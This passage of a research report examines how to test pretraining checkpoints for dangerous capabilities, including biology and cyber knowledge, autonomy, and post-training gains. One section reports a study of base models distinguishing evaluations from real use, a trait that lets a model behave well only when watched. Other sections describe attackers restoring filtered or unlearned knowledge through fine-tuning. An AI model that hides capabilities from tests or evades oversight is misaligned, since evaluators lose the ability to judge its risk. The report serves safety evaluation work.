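Partial credit can also mislead, because Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave higher probabilities to the wrong answers on multiple-choice tasks as well as the right one. Xia and colleagues saw the same in their 74 tasks, where scores improved as the gap between right and wrong options gradually widened. A developer who tracks only the probability of the right answer could mistake a general improvement in predicting text for progress on the task. Comparing that probability with those of plausible wrong answers reduces the risk.

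Some jumps remain even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) plots test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to climb. That value was about the same for models of different sizes and for different amounts of training, and the pattern also appeared with continuous measures. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the tests included MMLU, GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems), and a Chinese equivalent of each.

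Du and colleagues therefore defined an emergent ability by loss. If 0 stands for chance and L for the loss, then

score = f(L) if L is below the threshold η, and 0 otherwise,

where f rises as the loss falls. They then showed how this produces the older observation about size. With a fixed amount of data, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞, N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Setting L equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

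N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Loss falls smoothly as models get larger, but the score stays at zero until loss falls to a certain threshold. Loss also falls during a single training run, so such a skill can appear partway through. The threshold is hard to use as a warning because developers can locate it only with models that have already crossed it, and because its value depends on the text and tokenizer used to measure loss.

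Both sides may be partly right. Liu and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns many separate skills, each quite suddenly, roughly starting with those that lower the loss most. Thousands of small drops in the loss at different times would add up to a smooth curve.

A model's success rate on a long task can jump even if nothing inside the model changes suddenly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model succeeds at each with probability p, and any failure ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is p⁵⁰. The model finishes about 0.5% of the time when p is 90%, and about 61% of the time when p is 99%.

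| Success per step | 10-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model's accuracy on individual steps can rise steadily from 90% to 99% while its completion rate on long tasks stays near zero and then jumps. Scoring individual steps is therefore better for tracking progress, and testers could use those scores to estimate when the model will be able to complete a long task.

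The jump can still be dangerous. An autonomous cyberattack that stops at step 40 may do little damage, so the danger to the victim follows the right-hand column and can rise from negligible to serious over a fairly short stretch of training. Calling the jump an artifact of scoring accurately describes how models learn, but the harm jumps too if it also depends on completing every step. This argument is weaker when a person works with the model, because the person may be able to supply the steps that the model gets wrong. Partial ability is then already useful, and the danger rises more gradually.

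Testing with few attempts makes the jump look sharper. At a 90% success rate per step, a tester who makes 20 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who loses nothing by failing and can make 100 attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real steps are not independent, and a good agent can recover from a mistake. If a model that succeeds at 90% of steps also repairs half its failures, it effectively succeeds at 95%, and its chance of finishing the 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 8%. Self-correction could therefore matter much more on long tasks than on the short questions that Essential AI used. However, repairing mistakes in a live computer system is a different skill from finding an error in a math solution.

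### What arrives at the end

Some of the largest gains in base models come after pretraining has finished, in the mid-training stage. Ettinger and colleagues tested their models after each stage on several groups of benchmarks. These are the average scores for four groups:

| Model and stage | Math | Code | Multiple choice, science and technology | Open question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, after pretraining | 12.7 | 7.1 | 61.0 | 68.6 |
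| After the mid-training stage | 41.7 | 10.4 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B, after pretraining | 33.2 | 16.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| After the mid-training stage | 53.9 | 20.5 | 75.3 | 79.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| After the mid-training stage | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 71.3 |
| After long-context extension | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 | 72.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B, after pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
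| After the mid-training stage | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 79.4 |
| After long-context extension | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 | 79.7 |

The short mid-training stage added 36.3 points to the smaller Olmo 3 model's math score, more than all of pretraining added. A review of the larger model on the last day of pretraining would have been a poor predictor of its math ability two days later.

The figures don't separate the effect of the selected data from that of the falling learning rate. A lower learning rate should help a little with everything, while selected data should help mainly with the subjects selected. In both Olmo 3 models, scores rose by more than 20 points in math, 10 to 12 in code, and about 3 in the other two groups. Most of the fall in the learning rate had also come earlier, during pretraining. The selected data therefore probably account for most of the gain in math, and the learning rate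 for some of the small general improvement. Repeating the stage with ordinary pretraining text and the same falling learning rate would separate the two effects.

Other developers' models show the same pattern, but the size of the gains varies. Ettinger and colleagues also tested Marin, an open model from a project at Stanford. The 8-billion-parameter version's math score rose from 11.2 to 40.5 over its last big stage, while its code score rose from 8.0 to 20.8. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, rose from 46.1 to 72.8 in math over four late stages. The smaller Apertus model gained only about 10 points in math, from 19.2 to 29.3, despite training on 3 trillion more tokens. The size of the late gain depends heavily on the training recipe, so nobody can predict it from the pretraining checkpoint alone.

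It is easier to predict which skills will improve late in training. The Olmo team chose math, code and question-answering data for mid-training, and scores rose most in math and code. If a developer used computer-security exercises or virology papers instead, skills in those areas would probably improve, although the Olmo results don't test this. A reviewer who can see the planned mid-training data would know which dangerous skills to test for afterward.

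Merging models can also change their abilities late in training. The two parallel mid-training runs of the larger Olmo 3 model scored 66.8 and 65.4 in math, while the merged model, made by averaging their parameters, scored 69.7. Testing checkpoints from either run would have underestimated the merged model's ability.

The ability to work with long texts also comes late, because training on long sequences takes a lot of compute and developers leave it for a late stage. Before this stage, the Olmo 3 models handled about 8,000 tokens, and the record of an agent's work on a real software problem can easily be longer. An earlier checkpoint may therefore fail a long task because the early part of the record no longer fits, even if it could manage each step. After this stage, the larger model could work with 65,000 tokens, though less well than with shorter texts. On RULER, a set of artificial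 exercises such as finding a fact in a long document, it scored 96.1 out of 100 at 4,000 tokens and 79.7 at 65,000.

Developers train models to handle long texts at different points. Ettinger and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 learned to do this before its mid-training stage and Qwen 3 afterward, while GLM-4.5 learned it only after supervised fine-tuning. The amount of this training also varies, from under 20 billion tokens for some models to 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. A model at the "end of pretraining" may therefore be able to read a short book or only a few chapters. An evaluator comparing checkpoints from two companies would need to know which stages each checkpoint had been through.

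### When scores go down

Later checkpoints are usually better, but they can get worse in particular subjects. The extension to long documents lowered the larger Olmo 3 model's math score by 8.3 points and the smaller one's by 5.4. The two parallel mid-training runs had differed by only 1.4 points, so a drop of this size is unlikely to be chance. The team had expected this trade-off from early trials, in which a mix with 66% long documents lowered a group of general scores by 2.5 points and a mix with 34% lowered them by 0.8. They chose the 34% mix.

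Mid-training can do similar damage outside the subjects it favors. K2-V2's score for open question answering fell from 77.1 to 69.4 in the first of its late stages, while its math score rose by 14 points. The question-answering score had recovered only to 75.6 by the end. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that scores on HellaSwag, Jeopardy and LAMBADA fell during mid-training for two models with different designs. These benchmarks test common sense, trivia and guessing the last word of a passage, all quite close to what a model practices during ordinary pretraining.

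Models forget some things during pretraining. Xia and colleagues found that a substantial number of predictions got worse as training went on. In larger models, many of these later improved again, so a skill that fades at one checkpoint may return at a later one.

Neighboring checkpoints also differ for no obvious reason. The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 1.51 on the how-to test at step 1,140,000, then 1.49 and 1.59 at the next two checkpoints tested, but these differences are too small to mean anything. Essential AI found a larger difference in the 32-billion-parameter model, where one checkpoint, from 1.19 trillion tokens into training, was so far from the trend that the company left it off the graph. Loss can also spike suddenly during training, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes as costly and harmful to the final model, and a checkpoint saved during a spike could look much weaker than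 those on either side.

To track how a skill is developing, testers should average scores across several neighboring checkpoints, but they should judge danger from each checkpoint individually. If one checkpoint out of five can reliably carry out an attack, that checkpoint is dangerous even if the other four can't. If the score drops at the next checkpoint, testers should test again before concluding that the danger has passed.

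Longer pretraining can even make a model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early Allen Institute model with about a billion parameters. The checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens into pretraining scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the one from 2.3 trillion, although the base model had kept improving in between. The researchers found that a model's parameters become more sensitive to change as pretraining continues, so the same fine-tuning does more damage to what it has already learned.

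The effect may be small in the largest models, because developers seldom train them for as long relative to their size. OLMo-1B had seen roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 170 for the larger Olmo 3 model. But the effect complicates tests on fine-tuned copies. If the copies get weaker from one checkpoint to the next, the base model may have lost the skill or become easier for fine-tuning to damage. Repeating the fine-tuning with a lower learning rate would help to tell the two apart. The effect also matters to developers that keep old checkpoints, because the latest one isn't always the most useful to someone who steals and fine-tunes it.

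## Which dangerous capabilities have been found in models before post-training?

Researchers have found weapons-related biology knowledge in finished base models. They have also found a limited ability to fix software without help in finished base models and in checkpoints from partway through training. There is much less public evidence on cyberattacks, deception and persuasion.

Tests on checkpoints from partway through pretraining provide the most direct evidence, but they are also the rarest. Most studies test base models that have finished pretraining. In some domains, the only scores come from post-trained models, so researchers have to infer what the base model could do from a model that may have gained capabilities in post-training.

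Company reports can blur the difference between base models and post-trained ones. Bowen and colleagues use "pre-mitigation" for any model that refuses nothing. This is usually a helpful-only version that has had post-training, although the term sounds as if it means a base model. Its score is only indirect evidence of what the earlier checkpoint could do.

### Biology and chemistry

Much of the public research on hazardous knowledge relies on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 four-option questions published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Of these, 1,520 cover biology, 2,225 cybersecurity and 412 chemistry. Later researchers use a slightly smaller set, with 1,273 biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions according to *ICCU* (2026). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at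 least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

A public exam on building weapons would help people build them, so the questions test related knowledge instead. The question writers first described how an attack would proceed. In biology, an attacker would think of a threat, find a design, then build, test and improve it. The writers then asked about earlier research, neighboring topics and individual components. The biology topics include the history of bioweapons, research on making viruses more transmissible, and the viral vectors used in gene therapy.

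Experts removed anything they considered sensitive from the public test, including 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Two open chat models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This suggests the public score is a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge, although two models are a small sample.

WMDP doesn't test hands-on skill. Some questions concern troubleshooting in the laboratory, but choosing the right explanation for a failed experiment is much easier than getting the experiment to work. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can obtain materials, plan a project or explain a step to a confused beginner. Li and colleagues argue that knowledge still matters, because automated and outsourced laboratories may remove some practical obstacles and certain facts help people get around the others.

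Li and colleagues regard a low score on WMDP as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. It may also have memorized them from the open-access papers behind many of the questions. *Token Buncher* (2025) notes that a significant part of WMDP is benign specialist knowledge, such as the advantages of one method of screening DNA orders over another. Li and colleagues suggest using a high score as a trigger for closer testing by experts, which would suit checkpoints because WMDP takes little compute to run.

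The paper's own results come from post-trained models, although its table labels some of them "base", meaning before the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge. GPT-4 scored 81.6% in biology and 59.7% in chemistry. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored 65.5% in biology and 44.2% in chemistry. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of the base model Mistral-7B. The table gives no score for Mistral-7B, but that model probably had most of this knowledge already, because ordinary chat training contains little virology.

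### Models trained without the biology

*Deep Ignorance* tests much more directly where biology knowledge comes from. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only how they filtered the data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion mid-training tokens that included more scientific papers and worked questions. None of the models in the table below had post-training.

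To build the filters, the researchers had another model extract 6,178 scientific terms from about 15,000 papers on threat-related biology. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of mid-training documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents, and the filter removed only about 5% of the documents in that stage.

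| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Questions that other models answered unseen | Remaining questions | Each answer scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the program scored each answer separately, both filtered models did no better than guessing. With 1,076 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between 22.4% and 27.6%. On the stricter multiple-choice set, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Filtering hardly reduced the models' general knowledge.

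Always choosing the longest answer would score higher on the full set than the filtered models, which scored about 40%, so a checkpoint with a similar score may know very little about the subject. A rising score can also mislead. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents with deliberate errors, scores often went up. They suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

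They also checked whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice exams. Training on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, with the hazardous biology removed, raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points. The gap between them remained, so it probably reflects a difference in knowledge.

The researchers simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on threat-related papers, but this largely failed to restore the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added in post-training typically fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text.

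O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. Finding good text to train on may be harder. The researchers used a collection of papers that came with WMDP, but a real attacker might have to assemble one.

These results suggest that models learn this knowledge from a small share of the documents they process before post-training, and that later training on unrelated text doesn't add it. Testing a finished base model should therefore show fairly accurately which biology facts the final product will know, unless the developer adds more biology in post-training.

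It is less clear from the results when during training the models acquire the knowledge. Every filtered model had filters in both pretraining and the science-heavy mid-training stage, so the experiment can't separate the two stages' contributions. The project released copies of the models from just before mid-training, which would allow a direct comparison.

Biology knowledge may well appear early in larger training runs. The unfiltered model processed 550 billion tokens in total, less than a tenth of what a model of about the same size, the smaller Olmo 3 model, processed in pretraining. A developer who tests only at the end of such a run may find the knowledge months after it appeared, particularly with a much larger model.

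Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of another model, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. A finished product with a search tool could therefore use hazardous facts that its base model didn't know, though its users could also search for those facts themselves.

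The only evidence for chemistry is the scores of post-trained models. *Deep Ignorance* covers only biology. Chemistry facts probably also come from pretraining text, but this is inferred by analogy with biology. The chemistry set has only 408 questions, so a guessing model's score has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and small changes between checkpoints would mean little.

### Cyberattacks

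WMDP's cybersecurity questions mostly test whether a model knows how attacks work and can read code. Of the 2,225 in the original set, 1,090 ask about a piece of low-level code, a single function or a captured packet of network data. Another 272 cover breaking into a system, and 182 cover what attackers do afterward. A few involve writing very simple exploits, but the model never runs a command or has to recover from a failed attempt.

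The post-trained models in Li and colleagues' study did worse here than in biology. GPT-4 scored 51.8%, 9 points above Zephyr-7B, compared with a 16-point gap in biology. The smaller gap makes the test less useful for telling a weak checkpoint from a strong one.

Some questions don't test dangerous knowledge at all. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 out of a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions to be harmless. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the test as a whole. If it lost all its dangerous knowledge and guessed on the other 108 questions, but kept its 58% on the harmless ones, its score would be

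(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

If it got all 20 harmless questions right, the figure would be 37%. A checkpoint that scores in the low or mid-30s may therefore know some ordinary computer security but nothing an attacker would need.

Cybersecurity knowledge also seems to come from a wider range of text than biology knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) compared the correct WMDP answers with the collections of hazardous text released alongside the questions. In biology, 92.9% of answers shared at least one long word with the collection, compared with 46.1% in cybersecurity. Many of the matches in both subjects were coincidences. Models may learn much of the remaining cybersecurity knowledge from ordinary programming text, which developers want to keep in the training data. If so, a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would be harder to build for cybersecurity, and models' cybersecurity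 knowledge would grow with their general coding skill.

Li and colleagues used a method called unlearning to suppress the cybersecurity knowledge in Mistral-7B, a base model, then fine-tuned the model on more cybersecurity text. Its cybersecurity score recovered, so unlearning would not have stopped someone who had the parameters from restoring the capability.

Finding and exploiting a flaw in an unfamiliar system can take dozens of steps, and none of these experiments gave a base model such a task. The closest results come from Qin and colleagues, who tested six finished base models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of harmless command-line tasks. The models completed 12.5% to 26.7% of the tasks per attempt, and 20% to 45% at least once in eight attempts.

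Command-line tasks require some of an attacker's skills, such as exploring a system and interpreting error messages, but they don't require finding unknown vulnerabilities or evading defenders. The scores make it plausible that some base models could carry out simple attacks with a suitable prompt, but confirming this would require a test in an isolated network. WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can act on a computer system, so a checkpoint review that used only WMDP would miss the most important ability for cybersecurity.

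### Autonomy and AI research

Autonomy, by contrast, has been tested partway through a training run. Qin and colleagues tested nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified. The score rose sharply when training introduced records of agents at work and longer texts, then slowly, reaching 30.0% at the end of the second-to-last stage and 30.7% at the end of the last.

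Smaller gains also matter for early warning. Over the last third of general pretraining, the model's bug-fixing score rose by 2.2 percentage points, while its average on ordinary tests of knowledge, math, reasoning and code rose by only 0.25 points. A developer watching only the ordinary tests would have thought that progress had nearly stopped. A similar gap appeared late in the fourth stage, but the bug-fixing gain was only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

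*No Second Run* (2026), a report on training another 30-billion-parameter model, describes the same problem. The base model's scores sometimes seemed to stall while lightly fine-tuned copies kept improving, so the team judged checkpoints partly by how they performed after light fine-tuning.

In the transcripts from Qin and colleagues' tests, the model produced a usable change to the code in 36% of attempts before it was trained on records of agents, and in 64% one stage later. At that later stage, it also ran tests on its own work in 66% of attempts. A reviewer could track these behaviors across checkpoints and notice progress before the model completes many tasks.

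Among the finished base models, Qwen3.5-35B scored highest, at 39.2% per attempt. Switching from one scaffold to another raised the share of bugs fixed by the smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 21.9% to 33.0%, but the same switch lowered the older Qwen3-30B's share from 7.4% to 4.0%. Testing with a single scaffold can therefore seriously understate one model's ability while giving a fair picture of another's, so a tester would want to try at least two.

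The models were also unreliable. With the first scaffold, the base model MiMo-V2.5 fixed 59% of the bugs at least once in eight attempts, but only 16% every time. Qwen3-30B failed at least once on every bug. A model acting alone for days would need to succeed far more consistently.

Long tasks are especially hard to test on base models because the models often fail to continue after a setback or to submit their work. After a failed test, the Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 base models made another valid change in only about 30% of cases. They formally submitted their work in 21% and 27% of attempts, respectively. In a task with hundreds of steps, such lapses could hide a model's ability to do the difficult parts.

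The test setup also limits what the scores show. Fixing a bug in at most 30 steps, after an opening taken from a finished model, is much less demanding than obtaining money and computers, copying itself to those computers and staying in operation. The scores measure some of the skills that an autonomous model would need, but not its ability to combine them over days.

Base models may soon be easier to test this way, because developers have begun to teach agent skills before post-training. The long-context stage of training in *No Second Run* included more than 100 billion tokens of agents' work, based on 220,000 proposed software changes. After fine-tuning on only 6 billion tokens, with no reinforcement learning, the model had the highest average score on four agent tests of all the models compared, including some that had been through full post-training. The team warns that the models weren't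 compared under equal conditions, but the result suggests that the base model already had much of the necessary skill.

It is harder to judge whether base models can do AI research. Software work is a large part of it, so the bug-fixing scores are somewhat relevant. Qin and colleagues also tested base models on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, and the models answered between 14.6% and 29.4% correctly. Neither test measures whether a model can come up with a hypothesis, design an experiment or improve a training method.

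*No Second Run* describes AI agents helping with real AI research. They traced faults in the training system, built parts of the data pipeline and compared evidence from different teams. But these agents were separate from the model being trained, so their success is not evidence of what the checkpoints they helped produce could do.

### Awareness of tests, deception and persuasion

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only when someone is testing it. Telling the two apart is a capability, and changing behavior as a result is a propensity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for both in Olmo 3 models at four finished stages: the base model and the versions after each main part of post-training.

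They began with 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer of the model, the researchers recorded the internal activity after each prompt and averaged the differences:

v = (1/16) × Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻), with the sum running from i = 1 to 16

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are lists of numbers that represent the activity after the real-user prompt and the evaluator prompt, respectively. The result, v, points from "test" toward "real use". The researchers could then score any new prompt by how far its activity pointed along v. They tried this on real conversations and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty.

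The Olmo 3 base models already separated real conversations from test questions to some extent. The separation improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. In all six of the finished models in the study, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning a randomly chosen real conversation scored as more "real" than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

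This is moderate evidence at best. Choosing the best of many layers makes the result look stronger, and some layers in the Olmo models did worse than chance. Test questions also differ in style from ordinary conversations, so the method may partly have detected this difference. Random directions didn't work as well, but that doesn't rule out an effect of style.

The base models almost never mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each model and had another model check them for signs of test awareness. It found signs in 0.5% of answers from the smaller base model and 0.9% from the larger one. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 3.7% and 3.4%, and the larger reasoning model reached 6.1%.

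Nearly all of that increase consisted of weak or ambiguous remarks. Answers that showed explicit awareness of the test or tried to adapt to it were slightly rarer in the larger reasoning model (0.1%) than in its base model (0.5%). The internal signal also poorly predicted what a model would write about a particular prompt. The study therefore gives some evidence that base models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, but very little that they act on the difference. It doesn't show when during pretraining this ability appears.

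Another study shows how far a base model's propensities can change while its capabilities stay much the same. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Some of the training text was harmful material that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, and some was examples of refusals. The researchers introduced both at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, depending on the model. They trained one more model only on safe text, without either addition.

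They then gave each base model the beginning of a harmful request or text and measured how often it continued in a harmful way. With ordinary sampling, the models that got the safety text after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The models' average scores on seven standard capability tests all fell between 35.6% and 37.2%.

In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, leaving text out made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't state the facts. Willingness to go along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model may even need to learn what harm looks like before it can avoid it. A developer who filters out hazardous biology should therefore test separately how the model responds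 to harmful requests.

Neither of these projects measured deception or persuasion as an ability. MASK tests honesty, but Heidari and colleagues used its questions only to look for awareness of being tested. To measure persuasion, a tester would normally have the model talk with people and check whether their opinions changed, which is difficult with a model that may write both sides of the conversation. Fine-tuning a copy to hold a conversation would make the experiment possible, but the tester would need training examples that don't teach the copy to be unusually honest or manipulative, because this would affect the result.

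### The evidence by domain

| Domain | What a checkpoint can show | Strength of the evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Knowledge of facts related to weapons | Strong for finished base models, from controlled experiments at one small size | Hands-on skill, planning, and when the knowledge appears during a run |
| Chemistry | Probably knowledge of facts | Weak, inferred from post-trained models and from biology | Scores for base models and partway checkpoints |
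| Cybersecurity knowledge | Familiarity with attack methods, and reading short pieces of code | Moderate, mostly inferred from post-trained models | A test that excludes harmless questions |
| Cyberattacks | Some of the command-line skills an attack requires | Weak, from harmless tasks on finished base models | Finding and exploiting flaws over many steps |
| Autonomy | Success at fixing bugs, and progress in the behaviors behind it | Good for short software tasks, including nine checkpoints from one run | Reliable work over hours or days |
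| AI research | Coding and search skills that research uses | Weak and indirect | Designing experiments and improving training methods |
| Awareness of being tested | An internal difference between test prompts and ordinary ones | Moderate for finished base models in one family | Partway checkpoints, and whether the model changes its behavior |
| Deception and persuasion | Willingness to continue harmful text, which is a propensity | Very weak for either ability | Direct tests of whether the model can mislead or persuade people |

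## How much capability does post-training add?

Post-training can raise a model's score on a hard test several-fold, and researchers disagree about where the gain comes from. Some think post-training mostly brings out what the base model can already do, so that a task it solved once in fifty attempts becomes one it solves nearly every time. Others think post-training can create abilities that the base model doesn't have.

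The dispute matters most when a test finds nothing dangerous. If post-training only brings out existing abilities, a thorough enough test of a checkpoint could find almost everything the finished model will be able to do, so such a result would be good evidence about that model. But even a perfect test of the checkpoint would miss any abilities that post-training creates.

### An early measure of the gain

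Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for comparing techniques that improve a model after pretraining. They asked how much extra pretraining compute would have raised the score by the same amount. To work this out, a researcher measures the score of a model trained with compute C, applies the technique and measures the score again. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score:

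compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, math and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
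|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Teaching the model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a math test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | About 5 on science, over 67 on math | About 10% | Unchanged |
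| The same, plus a majority vote among many answers | Over 6 on science, over 2,000 on math | About 10% | Over 16 times on science, over 64 on math |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers rather than running experiments. The published scores often allowed them to estimate only a lower bound, and they had little confidence in any single figure. The wide range also shows that the gain depends heavily on the task. For example, base models barely follow instructions, but a little training fixes that.

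Several of these techniques require no training, so a tester can apply them to a checkpoint directly. Leaving out a technique with a gain of 5 is like testing a model trained with a fifth of the compute. Since later techniques may add more capability, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start somewhat below the dangerous capability level.

The measure doesn't settle the dispute, because a large gain could come from an ability the model already had or from a new one. It also dates from a time when fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Post-training has since become a much larger share of training. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by its figures about 18% of them came after pretraining.

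### Reinforcement learning with no worked examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on that model, also describes an experiment that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model with 671 billion parameters using reinforcement learning on math, programming and logic problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. It called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

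For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward r with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for format, meaning that the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer. The program then compared each reward with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Ignoring format, suppose one answer is correct and earns 1, and the other 15 earn 0. The correct answer gets an A of about 3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the rare correct answer.

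If all 16 answers are wrong, none scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from that problem. About 15% of groups of 16 include at least one correct answer if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, but only about 0.16% do if it solves it once in 10,000 attempts. This need for occasional successes is the best theoretical argument that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. The argument isn't conclusive, because practice on problems the model can sometimes solve could also help it solve harder ones.

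DeepSeek-R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer. Its score jumped after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, when the developers doubled the maximum answer length from about 33,000 tokens to about 66,000. A test with a low limit on answer length could miss much of this ability.

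The developers concluded that pretrained checkpoints have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable checker and enough compute can unlock it, which is close to saying the ability was already there. They also noticed that the base model's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned some of its reasoning from those. Even so, testing the base model with one attempt per problem would have given a score of 15.6% and little indication of how much it would improve with post-training.

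The gains were largest on the kinds of tasks used in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because those tasks take a long time to check. The finished DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base model.

### Giving the base model more attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, a base model should match the trained model given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In math, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. They gave both the same prompts, without solved examples.

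The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Two trained models with especially strong results on AIME began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, which still overtook them eventually.

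A base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could solve. The base model also already gave a fairly high probability to the kind of solutions the trained model produced, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. In one of their own training runs, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the success rate within 256 attempts fell. The training seems to have made the model concentrate on a few approaches and lose others.

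Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, reached a similar result by counting individual questions. Across the benchmarks they used, the models lost the ability to solve some questions after post-training and gained the ability to solve a smaller number of others. A base model may therefore have abilities that its finished version lacks, which matters for safety testing if someone steals the base model.

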